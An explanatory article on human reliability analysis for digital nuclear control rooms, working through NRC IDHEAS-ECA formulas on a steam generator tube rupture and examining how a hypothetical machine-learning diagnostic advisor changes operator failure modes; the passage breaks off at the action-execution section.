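# Human reliability analysis for computerized operator support in digital control rooms

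## What human reliability analysis estimates and what a digital control room changes

Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies the human failures that matter to the safety of an industrial plant and estimates how probable they are. Nuclear engineers developed most of its methods. An analyst takes a task, such as closing a valve during an accident, works out how the operators could get it wrong, and estimates the probability of failure. That probability goes into the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of how equipment faults and human failures combine to cause accidents.

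Most established methods date from control rooms with gauges, hand switches and paper procedures. Operators in newer plants sit at computer screens, operate valves with a mouse or touch screen, and follow procedures that software displays and sometimes partly evaluates. Researchers are also experimenting with software advisors that learn from data to diagnose plant faults. The categories and numbers from the older rooms may not still describe this work, especially when the software's advice can be wrong.

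### The human failure event

A steam generator tube rupture illustrates how the analyst's number is used. In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water at high pressure runs from the core through thousands of thin metal tubes inside a steam generator. Separate water around the tubes, at less than half that pressure, boils and drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, the reactor loses coolant as radioactive water flows into the steam side. The steam lines lead out of the containment building, so a relief valve opening on the damaged generator can release radioactive steam directly to the air.

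With the reactor shut down, the crew must identify which generator has the broken tube and isolate it by closing its steam and feedwater valves. They then cool the reactor through an intact generator and lower the reactor-side pressure until the leak stops. Time is limited because the leak keeps filling the damaged generator with water.

"The crew does not isolate the ruptured generator in time" is a human failure event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) recommends entering each such event in the PRA as a basic event, the smallest item in the model, just like a pump that does not start. The analyst should place it close to the component, system or function that the failure disables.

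The PRA needs a numerical probability of crew failure because it multiplies that probability by the frequency of the initiating event. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tube ruptures once in 500 years of operation and that crews fail to complete the isolation in time in one case out of a hundred. A rupture without timely isolation then has a frequency of 0.002 × 0.01, or 2 in 100,000 per year. If crews fail only once in a thousand cases, the frequency falls by a factor of ten, and another accident may dominate the plant's risk. A utility using the same hardware data could then make a different decision about where to spend money on training or equipment.

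A detailed estimate takes effort, so analysts usually begin with a deliberately pessimistic screening value. For events after an accident has begun, the NRC guide sets a minimum of 0.1 for a single event and 0.05 for several events together in one accident sequence. The joint minimum exists because human failures are rarely independent. A crew that has misread the accident may miss both the isolation and the cooldown for the same reason, so multiplying two small probabilities would make the plant look far safer than it is.

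The guide also calls for analyzing both whether the crew diagnoses the need to act and whether it carries out the action. Traditional assessments mostly covered errors of omission, in which nobody takes a required action. The NRC staff recommended that future analyses also look for errors of commission, in which an operator does something harmful, such as isolating the healthy generator. Wrong advice from a computer could plausibly lead to either kind of error.

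### One task, one probability

Closing the feedwater isolation valve on the ruptured generator is one of the simplest control room tasks. Its human error probability (HEP) is the expected number of errors per opportunity in a given context. EMBRACE, a method developed by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), gives a base HEP of 0.00184, or about one error in 540 attempts, for operating a simple two-position control (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*).

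That base value assumes ordinary conditions. A performance-influencing factor (PIF), called a performance-shaping factor in many methods, is a feature of the context that raises or lowers the error probability. In EMBRACE, high stress has a weight of 5, which raises the error probability for the valve task to 0.0092. A complex human–machine interface has the same weight when the operator is manipulating equipment, but a weight of 3 when the crew is moving between procedures.

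The recovery failure probability is the chance that nobody notices and corrects an error in time to prevent damage. The operator may notice that the valve indicator has not changed, or a colleague may ask why the water level is still rising. If the recovery failure probability were 0.5 (a value assumed for illustration), the valve task's error probability would be 0.0092 × 0.5 = 0.0046 after accounting for recovery. A full EMBRACE analysis adds up the weighted probabilities of all the important small tasks before applying the recovery failure probability. It also adds a separate probability that the crew runs out of time.

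These probabilities are less precise than their decimals suggest. Kim and colleagues attach an error factor of 7 to an event probability of this size, which means the 95th percentile of the uncertainty range is seven times the median. Analysts can still use such estimates to rank failures, but they are a poor basis for arguing that 0.004 is safer than 0.005.

### From lookup tables to cognition

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), published in its standard form in 1983, is the best-known first-generation method. The analyst breaks a job into small activities, such as reading a meter or picking one switch from a row, and looks each up in a table of error probabilities. Cause-based decision trees, which Kim and colleagues also class as first-generation, replace the table with branching questions about why the crew might fail, such as whether the information is available or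 whether a procedure step is easy to skip. Each path through a tree ends in a probability.

Second-generation methods start with the situation and the operators' thinking. An analyst using A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA) searches for combinations of plant conditions and human factors that make a particular mistake likely, even for a competent crew. In the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), the analyst rates the general working conditions and infers how much control people have over their actions.

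The NRC's later Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) attempts to combine a model of cognition with data. The NRC wanted a method that covered situations outside the scope of older ones, and its commissioners had asked for either a single model or guidance on when to use each model. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* appeared in 2022. It models task failure as the failure of any of five macrocognitive functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and interteam coordination. Twenty performance-influencing factors (PIFs) describe the context, and the probabilities come from a database of human error data.

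The generations of methods differ more in their theory than in their numbers. In *Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, Boring (2014) pointed out that most methods then in use still relied on THERP's data. SPAR-H, a simplified method common in the United States, dropped THERP's activity types but kept probabilities derived from THERP.

Boring's paper argued more broadly that no existing method gave guidance on digital interfaces, although plants were already installing them. THERP's table for misreading displays has seven entries for analog meters and one for digital indicators, of the kind a control room had in 1983. An analyst could apply that table to a modern screen only by using it well beyond its purpose. ATHEANA was flexible enough to cover digital interfaces but left the analyst to invent most of the analysis. Boring also reported, from informal discussions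 with a vendor of small reactors, that every risk-significant human failure event the vendor had found so far involved a digital interface, and that the vendor had fallen back on conservative screening values.

Kim, in *Framework to Evaluate the Applicability of Human Reliability Data*, lists MERMOS, from the French utility EDF, and HuRECA, from KAERI, as responses to digital control rooms. Neither was much use to analysts elsewhere. Petermeier, Faßmann and Beck (2016), in *Method for Analyzing Operator Interactions with Computerized Interfaces*, found no sufficiently detailed public documentation of MERMOS and reported that nobody had yet applied HuRECA. Dedicated methods and data have appeared since, including EMBRACE and the Korean simulator records it draws on.

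Boring's paper also distinguishes two kinds of PIF that most methods treat identically, which helps in judging which parts of the old methods might carry over. Some PIFs are internal to the operator, such as workload or stress, and Boring expected these to work in much the same way whatever the technology. Others are external, such as the interface and the procedures, and what they mean can change completely from one control room to the next.

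### What operators do in the APR1400 control room

The APR1400 (Advanced Power Reactor 1400) is a Korean pressurized-water reactor with a fully digital control room. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) describes a room in which each operator sits at a personal workstation with four or five monitors, facing a large shared display. The shift supervisor directs the response, usually by working through a procedure. Board operators, typically divided between the reactor side and the turbine side, check readings and operate equipment on the supervisor's instruction, then report back.

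At an analog panel, the operator closes the feedwater valve by walking to the right place and turning a switch. In a digital control room, the operator opens the correct screen, selects the valve, and enters the command in a small control window. An on-screen control like this, connected to the equipment through software, is called a soft control. The window can also display the interlocks, which are the conditions that must hold before the valve will move, and can confirm that the valve has moved.

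The extra steps also add to the operator's workload. Petermeier and colleagues distinguish primary tasks, which concern the plant, from secondary tasks, such as finding a screen or arranging windows. Both draw on the same attention and memory, so an operator busy with screens may miss a change in the plant, and an operator absorbed by the plant may not look for an important screen. Screens also create a "keyhole effect", in which operators can see only a small part of the plant at once and must call up the rest.

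The resulting errors look familiar, though their causes may not. Porthin, Liinasuo and Kling, in *HRA of digital control rooms*, reproduce a list of six types for soft controls:

- omitting an operation
- choosing the wrong object
- performing the wrong operation
- confusing one control mode with another
- operating inadequately
- operating too late

Operators could always choose the wrong valve. With soft controls, they can select the wrong valve on the right screen or a valve of the right type on the wrong screen, and an analyst would look for different remedies for each error.

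The large display is meant partly to replace the shared view of the plant that the crew lost with the old panels. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Integration of Analog and Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) warns that operators at separate workstations find it harder to keep track of the whole plant and of each other. The same control may appear on several screens, so two people can work on the same equipment without realizing it. A fixed overview that everyone can see gives the crew a common reference, whatever each operator has open at their own workstation.

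### Support for detecting, diagnosing, planning and acting

A computerized operator support system is software that helps operators detect, diagnose, plan or act while they keep the authority to decide. The term covers everything from a filtered alarm list to a program that recommends what to do next, so it is more useful to label a system by the task it supports than by its product name.

| Task | Typical digital support | Use in a tube rupture |
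|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Alarm system that filters and ranks alarms; overview display | Makes falling reactor-side pressure stand out |
| Diagnosing | Comparison of plant readings with fault logic or a process model | Points to a ruptured tube and to the affected generator |
| Planning | Computer-based procedure; prediction of an action's effects | Displays the next step; estimates the effect of a cooldown |
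| Acting | Soft control with input checks and feedback; automatic steps | Confirms that the isolation valves have closed |

The four rows match the first four macrocognitive functions in IDHEAS. Diagnosis falls under understanding, and planning falls under decisionmaking. A real system can serve more than one function. The IAEA guide notes that operators also use alarms for diagnosis, and a computer-based procedure (an operating procedure shown on a screen) may gather plant data, evaluate the logic of a step or carry out the step. When the guide was published in 2010, software that could recommend control actions was still a possibility for later, more advanced systems.

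The diagnostic aids in that guide use logic and process models. For example, an engineer might write a rule that indicates a tube rupture if reactor-side pressure is falling and radiation in a steam line is high. The rule may be wrong or incomplete, but a person can read it and find the condition that failed.

A machine-learning advisor makes its diagnosis using a model trained on data, usually from simulated accidents because real ones are scarce. Training adjusts a large number of internal weights until the model's outputs match the known causes of the training cases. Nobody writes the diagnostic rule, and a person cannot read the reasons for a diagnosis from the weights.

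Its output is usually graded, so the screen might show "tube rupture, 0.85; small coolant leak, 0.10". Operators could easily take 0.85 to mean that the diagnosis is right 85 times in 100, but that reading is justified only if somebody has checked the scores against outcomes in similar conditions. Some rule-based systems also produce graded results, so this is a difference of degree.

Many diagnostic models distribute a total score of one among the accident types they learned. Given a combination of readings unlike anything in the training data, such a model still ranks those accident types, and the top score may be high. A rule-based system can also fail on these readings, but if it matches no rule, the crew can see that it has no diagnosis. The trained model may instead give them a wrong diagnosis with a high score. Designers can add a check for unfamiliar inputs, but that check also needs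 testing.

### A tube rupture without radiation readings

KAERI collected 165 training records from digital APR1400 simulators between 2017 and 2019. Park and colleagues list 20 scenarios, of which four are full tube ruptures, and three of those four add a further failure. In one of those three, which crews ran 11 times, the radiation detectors on the secondary (steam) side have failed. This scenario is a good running example because crews lack the clearest evidence of the rupture.

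Radioactivity in the steam system is the characteristic sign of a broken steam generator tube. If the radiation detectors stay at background levels, the crew still sees pressure and water level falling on the reactor side, but many other leaks cause the same changes. Steady conditions inside the containment building are evidence against a pipe break there. A rising water level in one steam generator, or an unexplained difference in feedwater flow between the generators, suggests a ruptured tube and indicates which generator it is in. The supervisor can also have a board operator ask the plant's chemists to sample the generators, though sampling takes time.

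Without an advisor, the crew has to combine these clues into a diagnosis while the detectors appear to rule out the correct one. The supervisor may reach a diagnostic step that depends on secondary radiation, get the answer "normal", and move on to the wrong procedure. Or a board operator may notice the rising generator level and question the detectors.

The second version of the example adds a machine-learning advisor to the same room. The advisor is hypothetical, since the support that Park and colleagues describe consists of systems such as advanced alarms and computerized procedures. If its training data included failed detectors, the advisor might identify the ruptured generator early and give the crew more time to isolate it. If not, it might rank an ordinary coolant leak first. That diagnosis would agree with the radiation readings, and the crew could take the agreement as confirmation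 even though the diagnosis was based partly on the same failed detectors.

In both versions, the human failure event is the crew's failure to isolate the ruptured generator in time. The advisor changes the ways this failure can happen, and therefore the error probability that an analyst has to justify.

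## How IDHEAS turns a task and its context into an error probability

IDHEAS is a family of reports that share one account of how people think and act in a plant, drawn from *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, a 2016 synthesis of psychological research. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) builds on that account to present a general method from which others can derive methods for particular uses. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute developed one of these, IDHEAS At-Power, for accidents that start with a fault inside the plant while the reactor is producing power.

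IDHEAS-ECA is the version most analysts would use to estimate an error probability. The NRC staff originally wanted a quick method for actions outside the control room in severe conditions, such as connecting portable pumps after a flood. They have since widened its scope to all nuclear uses, including digital control rooms, and describe it as technology neutral.

The analysis has eight steps. In the first four, the analyst describes the accident, defines the human failure event, works out how each important task could fail, and selects the features of the context that make failure more likely. The next three steps produce the probability, and the last covers uncertainty and dependence between failures. The NRC software helps from the fourth step onward, but NRC staff warn against starting there, because an analyst who skips the description can easily pick the wrong features or count one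 twice.

### From the accident to the critical tasks

The analyst first writes a narrative and a timeline from the crew's point of view. For the tube rupture with failed radiation detectors, the analyst would record that the detectors had failed before the tube broke, that the crew did not know this, and what the supervisor probably believed when reactor-side pressure began to fall. The narrative should also cover distractions that the plant's risk model leaves out, such as damage to equipment with no safety role.

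The analyst next defines the human failure event, including its timing. The time available runs from when the crew acknowledges the cue for action to when acting no longer helps. The time required is the time to think plus the time to act. If success means reaching a certain pressure, the analyst has to count the minutes the plant takes to reach it as well as the seconds needed to open a valve.

The analyst then looks for critical tasks. A task is critical if failing it is enough to cause the human failure event. The NRC staff advise starting with the whole event as a single task and splitting it only where the context differs between parts. The tube rupture is worth splitting because the failed detectors make it harder to identify the ruptured generator but have no effect on closing its valves once the crew has identified it.

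### Five failure modes and the layers beneath them

Each critical task can fail through one or more of the five macrocognitive functions. IDHEAS-ECA has one cognitive failure mode for each:

- failure of detection, such as not noticing the rising generator level
- failure of understanding, such as taking the rupture for an ordinary coolant leak
- failure of decisionmaking, such as choosing the wrong procedure despite a correct diagnosis
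- failure of action execution, such as closing a valve on the healthy generator
- failure of interteam coordination, such as a garbled request to the plant's chemists

The probability of each failure mode after detection, the first, is conditional on the success of the earlier functions. To estimate the chance of a decisionmaking failure, for example, analysts assume that the crew has already seen the right information and understood it. Interteam coordination applies only between separate teams. If the supervisor and a board operator misunderstand each other, the analyst counts the error under whichever of the first four functions they were performing together.

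IDHEAS-G goes into more detail by dividing each function into processors, the steps by which people carry it out. The five processors for understanding are selecting data, selecting or developing a mental model of the situation, fitting the data to the model, checking and revising the result, and passing it on. A crew could fail at the first step by trusting the dead detectors. A crew that doubted the detectors could still fail at the second if the only explanation anyone had in mind was a pipe break.

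Below the processors are cognitive mechanisms, the mental capacities each processor depends on, such as working memory. An operator who has to hold a dozen alarm messages in mind has less working memory left for comparing two generator levels, and so may fail to fit the data to a model even though every reading was visible. A feature of the context leads to error by overloading or misdirecting one of these capacities.

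In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst uses the processors only to confirm that a failure mode applies. The calculation has a single probability for failure of understanding, whichever of its five processors failed. This keeps the method usable but hides differences that could matter when someone wants to know what new software would change.

### Twenty factors and their attributes

The context enters through the method's 20 PIFs.

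| Category | Factors |
|---|---|
| Environment and situation | Accessibility and habitability of the work location; visibility; noise; cold, heat and humidity; resistance to physical movement |
| System | Transparency of systems and instrumentation; human–system interface; equipment and tools |
| Personnel | Staffing; procedures, guidelines and instructions; training; teamwork and organizational factors; work processes |
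| Task | Information availability and reliability; scenario familiarity; task complexity; multitasking, interruption and distraction; mental fatigue; time pressure and stress; physical demands |

A factor such as "procedures" is too broad to rate directly, so each factor has a list of attributes, which are specific conditions that make errors more likely. One example is a procedure that exists but does not fit the situation. Good conditions affect the calculation only by removing or weakening attributes, so excellent training can remove "the scenario is unfamiliar" but does not otherwise lower the error probability.

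Three of the factors set the base probability of each failure mode: scenario familiarity, information availability and reliability, and task complexity. They set the base because every task takes place in some scenario, with some information and some level of difficulty. The other 17 factors modify that base probability.

### The formulas

The overall probability of the human failure event, P, combines a cognitive component, Pc, with a time component, Pt:

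P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pc is the probability that the crew gets something wrong even though it has enough time. Pt is the probability that the crew runs out of time even though it works normally and makes no mistakes. The analyst treats perceived time pressure as a PIF, so it counts toward Pc rather than Pt.

An event with m critical tasks (CT) fails if any of them fails, and a critical task fails if any of its n applicable cognitive failure modes (CFM) occurs:

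Pc = 1 − (1 − P(CT1))(1 − P(CT2)) … (1 − P(CTm))

P(CT) = 1 − (1 − P(CFM1))(1 − P(CFM2)) … (1 − P(CFMn))

The base probability of each failure mode uses the same pattern, with one term each for information (INF), scenario familiarity (SF) and task complexity (TC):

P(CFM base) = 1 − (1 − P(INF))(1 − P(SF))(1 − P(TC))

If none of the three factors causes any difficulty, the formula gives zero, so the analyst instead uses a minimum error probability of 0.0001 for detection and action execution and 0.001 for the other three failure modes. The NRC staff consider these the lowest probabilities a crew can achieve when colleagues check each other's work.

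The remaining factors modify the base through weights:

P(CFM) = P(CFM base) × [1 + (w1 − 1) + (w2 − 1) + … + (wn − 1)] / Re

Each weight w is the error rate when the attribute is present divided by the rate when it has no effect. Re is a recovery factor, which is 1 by default and higher if the crew has a real chance to notice and correct the mistake. It is the inverse of the probability that recovery fails, so an Re of 2 means the crew fails to correct half of its errors.

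The time component is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available:

Pt = P(Treqd > Tavail) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] · f(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

Here F is the cumulative distribution of the time required and f is the probability density of the time available. Both times are uncertain, because crews work at different speeds and accidents develop differently. The NRC staff recommend a lognormal distribution for the time required, since most crews take about the same time but a few take much longer.

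### The tube rupture without an advisor

The following calculation applies these formulas to the tube rupture with failed radiation detectors. The probabilities and weights come from the NRC tables. The choice of attributes is illustrative, and another analyst might choose others.

The first critical task, identifying the ruptured generator and deciding to isolate it, involves detection, understanding and decisionmaking. The second, closing the valves, involves action execution. Interteam coordination does not apply if the crew can reach the diagnosis without the chemists' sample.

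For scenario familiarity, the best match is a scenario that crews train for but seldom meet, which has a value of 0.01 for understanding and decisionmaking and 0.001 for detection and action execution. For task complexity, each function has its own value. In detection, the crew compares readings to spot something abnormal (0.001). In understanding, it relates a coolant loss with steady containment conditions to a rising level in one generator (0.02). In decisionmaking, it decides to transfer to another procedure based on a few cues (0.0045). In action execution, it performs the isolation by following a straightforward procedure with many steps (0.001).

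The information factor applies only to understanding and decisionmaking. Its value for understanding is 0.2 because the radiation detectors are not working, so the crew lacks a key indication. The value for decisionmaking is zero here because that failure mode applies only after the crew has made the right diagnosis.

Time pressure, one of the other 17 factors, also applies because the leak keeps filling the generator and the crew knows it. Its weight differs for each failure mode. The rest of the factors stay at "no impact", and Re stays at 1.

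| Failure mode | Scenario familiarity | Information | Task complexity | Base probability | Time-pressure weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.001 | not applicable | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 2 | 0.0040 |
| Understanding | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.224 | 2 | 0.448 |
| Decisionmaking | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.0145 | 1.15 | 0.0166 |
| Action execution | 0.001 | not applicable | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 3 | 0.0060 |

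For understanding, the base is 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.02) = 0.224, and time pressure doubles it. Combining the four results gives a Pc of 0.46. On these assumptions, nearly half of crews would fail to isolate the generator correctly, and almost all of the failures would be misdiagnoses.

The time component, Pt, depends on two distributions, the time crews need and the time available. In an example from NRC staff, half of crews finish within 20 minutes and 95 percent within 24, while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. Using those times for the tube rupture gives a Pt of 0.0029, which hardly changes the total error probability.

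Pt depends heavily on how much crews vary, though. For control room actions, the staff also offer a default spread, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory derived from recorded completion times. This default is more than twice as wide as the spread in the example. With the same medians of 20 and 30 minutes, it raises Pt to about 0.085. It is worth asking where an analyst got the spread before accepting a small Pt.

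### Which attribute moves the result

Removing one difficulty at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Pc |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| Scenario fully familiar | 0.44 |
| All tasks simple | 0.43 |
| No time pressure | 0.24 |
| Radiation detectors working | 0.084 |

The missing indication accounts for most of the failure probability. With working detectors, the probability falls by more than four-fifths, while making the scenario routine barely changes it. This suggests that spending in this plant should go toward better information for diagnosis rather than better valve controls.

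However, the size of the effect depends on which table entry the analyst chooses. The table has an entry for a missing key indication (0.2) and a milder one for when a small portion of the key information is missing (0.05). The crew in this scenario still has generator levels, feedwater flows and containment readings, so an analyst could reasonably defend the milder entry, which gives a Pc of 0.18. Another analyst might choose the entry for misleading information (0.3) because the detectors mislead the crew by reading normal. Pc would then be 0.65, more than three times as high for the same accident, crew and formulas.

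The analyst can also apply an attribute in the wrong place. If they enter the missing indication under decisionmaking as well as understanding, Pc rises from 0.46 to 0.59 only because they have counted the dead detectors twice. The NRC staff try to prevent this by having analysts rate the three base factors first and leave out any later attribute that describes the same difficulty.

Recovery is harder to quantify. The crew might correct a wrong diagnosis when the generator level keeps rising. The staff list conditions for giving credit but no values for Re: the crew can still go back and do the task properly, a cue reveals the mistake, somebody is responsible for watching for it, and enough time remains. In IDHEAS At-Power, experts estimated factors between 2 and 20 for trained control room crews. Applied to the understanding failure here, that range would put Pc between 0.24 and 0.05. An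 undated NRC status table for the IDHEAS family listed the planned recovery guidance as still to be determined, so the analyst must choose and justify a value for now. A large Re is doubtful because the base probabilities already come partly from people who checked their own or each other's work.

The treatment of the interface matters most for a digital control room, and the example treats the interface as having no effect. The NRC worksheet provides a ready-made justification for this choice, which is that the action takes place in the main control room and the design of that room meets regulatory requirements. An analyst may use this justification as easily for a digital control room as for an analog one.

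But the tables also contain an attribute for related information that is scattered or that operators cannot view all at once, which describes the keyhole effect fairly well. It has a weight of 1.5 for detection and 2 for understanding. Adding it to the example raises Pc from 0.46 to 0.68. None of the interface attributes has any weight for decisionmaking, so that factor would not account for a screen that steered a well-informed crew toward the wrong option.

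### Where the numbers come from

The NRC staff derived the base probabilities and weights from human error data they had gathered by July 2019. They trusted operational data from nuclear plants most and laboratory experiments with students least. Where several sources covered the same attribute, the staff based the value on the most realistic source and used the others to adjust it. Much of the table still required interpolation and engineering judgment.

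Some entries are placeholders. A weight of 1.1 means that studies found a harmful effect but did not quantify it. A weight of 1.2 means that researchers measured some effect on performance, such as higher workload, that the staff could not convert into an error rate. All six staffing attributes have a weight of 1.1 for every failure mode. These low weights reflect a lack of data, so they are not evidence that staffing hardly matters.

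The placeholders can also produce odd results. The lack of a colleague to check one's work has a weight of 1.1 under staffing but 10 under work processes for detection and action execution. An analyst who lists the problem under staffing therefore gets a much lower error probability than one who lists it under work processes. The highest weight in the work-process table is 50, for the effect of poor prioritization and scheduling on understanding and decisionmaking. It comes from three experts, and the staff require anyone who uses it to document the uncertainty.

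The complete method has had little testing. At a workshop in 2019, six analysts used the software on actions with portable equipment, but they skipped the description of the accident and the identification of critical tasks. The NRC staff say the workshop was neither verification nor validation. In 2021, another six analysts applied the method and its guidance on dependence to six examples. As the staff describe them, neither exercise compared the predicted probabilities with how often real crews failed.

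The tables also give single values without uncertainty ranges, which the staff hope to add later. For the tube rupture, the analyst therefore has to estimate an uncertainty range around the figure of 0.46, mainly by trying other defensible attributes as above.

### Adding or multiplying the factors

The formula for a failure mode adds the weights of the attributes. Three attributes that each double the error rate therefore raise it by a factor of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. If their effects multiplied, the factor would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

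The diagnosis with working radiation detectors has a base probability of 0.0298. If the crew is under time pressure, has to gather related readings from several screens, and is dealing with an instrumentation system whose behavior it cannot easily predict, each of these factors has a weight of 2 for understanding. The failure probability is then 0.12 if their effects are added and 0.24 if they are multiplied.

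Whether to add or multiply depends on how the difficulties affect people. If two difficulties use the same mental capacity, the second may do little further harm once that capacity is full, and multiplying would overstate their combined effect. But one difficulty can also keep people from compensating for another. An operator with enough time can cope with scattered readings by checking the screens one by one. Time pressure prevents this, so the combined effect of the two difficulties may be greater than either their sum or their product.

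The NRC staff treat adding the weights as an approximation. They cite examples in the IDHEAS-G report where a sum of weights does not describe the combined effect of related factors well, and they list such interactions among the things future versions should model. The agency has also sponsored a project on how to account for the effects of PIFs on error probabilities. The NRC project report describes one part of this project, a literature review and interviews with developers of HRA methods, the results of which are meant to inform the guidance in IDHEAS-ECA.

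The formula also has no upper limit, so it can give impossible probabilities when conditions are bad. With the detectors failed, the base probability for understanding is 0.224, and the same three attributes raise it to 0.90 by addition. One more serious attribute takes it past 1. A procedure that does not match the situation has a weight of 17 for understanding, which is enough to do this alone. Multiplying the weights would exceed 1 sooner, so changing the rule for combining them would not solve the problem. In such cases the analyst can conclude only that failure is very likely, and cannot meaningfully rank one bad situation against another.

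### Stetkar's review

The method's most persistent outside reviewer has been John Stetkar, a risk analysis consultant. He followed the drafts through meetings of a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent panel that advises the NRC. Two days after the first meeting, he wrote to the director of the NRC's risk analysis division to expand on comments about IDHEAS-G that he had made in person (Stetkar, 2019, *Comments on Draft NUREG-2198*). The subcommittee considered a revised draft a year later, and Stetkar sent more comments the day after that meeting (Stetkar, 2020, *Comments on Draft NUREG-2198*).

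Shortly afterward, Stetkar (2020) reviewed the quantification method in *Comments and Questions on RIL-2020-02*, a 98-page examination of the February 2020 version of IDHEAS-ECA. He first objected that IDHEAS-ECA cited an August 2019 draft of IDHEAS-G, although the staff had since issued a newer one. This mattered because IDHEAS-ECA takes its guidance on describing the accident and identifying tasks from IDHEAS-G, so an analyst who followed the citation would have worked from superseded instructions.

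The final 2022 version cites the published 2021 IDHEAS-G report, which settles that point. It also includes thanks to Stetkar for an in-depth review, but the acknowledgment does not show which of his objections the staff accepted or rejected, or why. That would be useful to know because the method depends so much on judgment.

### When one failure leads to another

The analysis so far covers a single human failure event. The risk model also needs the probability of a later failure, such as a missed cooldown, given that the crew has already failed to isolate the generator.

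The guidance for this, IDHEAS-DEP, follows the same logic as the rest of the IDHEAS family. In the NRC's explanation of the underlying model, the analyst asks how the first failure changes the context of later actions and identifies the failure modes, factors and attributes it affects. NRC staff issued the guidance in 2021 and requested public comment on it on 25 November 2025, in *Research Information Letter Report* (2025). PolicyRisk (2025), a service that tracks federal notices, gives the deadline as 26 January 2026.

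In the tube rupture, the error probability for the cooldown depends on why the first action failed. If the crew mistook the rupture for an ordinary coolant leak, it will begin the cooldown with the same misunderstanding. The analyst could then select the attribute for a mismatched mental model, which has a base value of 0.026 for understanding and decisionmaking. The worked example used 0.01 for scenario familiarity. If the crew diagnosed the rupture correctly but closed the wrong valve, that attribute would not apply, but the crew may have lost several minutes finding the mistake. That leaves less time for the cooldown and raises Pt for the second event, even if nobody makes another error.

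## IDHEAS failure modes for an operator reading machine-learning advice

The tube rupture calculation gave a cognitive error probability (Pc) of 0.46 for a crew working without an advisor. Suppose the same crew has a machine-learning advisor on one of its screens. The advisor scores and ranks the possible accidents, proposes a plan, and can prepare a sequence of valve movements for an operator to approve with one click.

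No attribute in the IDHEAS-ECA tables refers to advice from software, so the analyst has to look for attributes that describe the mistakes an operator could make when using it. The NRC staff remind analysts that computerized interfaces and supporting systems add work for the crew. This reminder covers the effort of using an advisor but not the consequences of believing it.

### Detection

A board operator who keeps watching the advisor's ranking may not look at the steam generator levels. In IDHEAS, this is a failure of the second detection processor, which covers selecting and attending to sources of information.

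One candidate attribute is "Cues for detection are not obvious", which covers information that people have to search for because no alarm or instruction points to it. Its base probability is 0.05. If the analyst uses this value in place of the 0.001 in the original example, the probability of a detection failure rises from 0.004 to 0.10. The attribute fits only partially, because the generator level is as visible as it was before the advisor was introduced, but the operator has less reason to look at it.

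The training attribute "Inadequate training or experience with sources of information" fits better when the crew does not know the advisor's limits. Its examples include the failure modes of those sources, so it closely matches a crew that has never learned that the advisor takes its input from the radiation detectors. The attribute's weight for detection is 14, which raises the failure probability to 0.03.

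The analyst also has to decide whether the missed reading is a failure of detection or of understanding. The NRC guidance assigns the initial gathering of information to detection and any further search to resolve a conflict or settle a diagnosis to understanding. An operator who never looks at the generator levels has therefore failed at detection, while one who sees the advisor's diagnosis but does not check it against the levels has failed at understanding.

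### Understanding

A crew can anchor on a diagnosis, accepting the first explanation it sees and interpreting later evidence to fit it. If the advisor ranks an ordinary coolant leak first, the crew might attribute the rising steam generator level to a feedwater problem. Two of the processors for understanding describe this well: selecting a mental model, and checking and revising the result.

The closest attribute is "Bias or preference for wrong strategies exists, mismatched mental models", with a base probability of 0.026. It describes the crew's state of mind but has only one level, so a supervisor who leans slightly toward the advisor's diagnosis gets the same value as one who will not consider any other.

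Misreading the confidence score is harder to classify. An operator may read the score as a tested probability when nobody has tested it. The interface table's attribute "Inconsistent interpretation of displays", which has a weight of 5.7 for understanding, would apply if the supervisor and a board operator read the score differently, but not if the whole crew misread it the same way.

The training attribute for sources of information describes the problem much better, since the crew has not learned what it can and cannot infer from the score. But the NRC table gives that attribute a weight only for detection and marks it as not applicable to understanding. The operator has read the score correctly and misjudged what it means, which is an error of understanding, so the calculation for that error cannot include the one attribute with suitable wording.

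### Decisionmaking

If a crew accepts a bad plan because it believes the advisor's wrong diagnosis, the failure is one of understanding. Counting the bad plan as a decisionmaking failure too would count the same mistake twice. A decisionmaking failure occurs when the crew understands the situation correctly but still accepts a bad plan. For example, the crew knows which steam generator has the broken tube but accepts a plan that delays isolating it in order to keep cooling through both generators.

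The procedures table gives the attribute "Procedure is available but does not match the situation" a weight of 17 for decisionmaking. The factor covers guidelines and instructions as well as procedures, so an analyst could argue that it includes a plan on a screen. The analogy is imperfect because plant staff write and validate a procedure before an accident, whereas the advisor produces its plan during one. The standard NRC worksheet text allows "no impact" for procedures when operators follow the emergency operating procedures, but an analyst should not extend that allowance to an unvalidated plan.

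IDHEAS has a closer match for rejecting a sound plan, a training attribute worded "Not trained to seek confirmatory information when dismissing critical data". It has a weight of 10 for both understanding and decisionmaking, and applies almost word for word to a supervisor who dismisses correct advice without asking anyone to check the generator levels.

IDHEAS-ECA also has two attributes for systems whose behavior or failure modes are not transparent to the crew. Each has a weight of 2 for understanding and none for decisionmaking, so opacity can raise the error probability when the system gives a diagnosis but not when it gives a plan.

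Accepting a bad plan may also lead to an error of commission, which would need its own human failure event in the risk model. Xing and colleagues list the treatment of errors of commission as an area of IDHEAS-G that needs more research.

### Action execution

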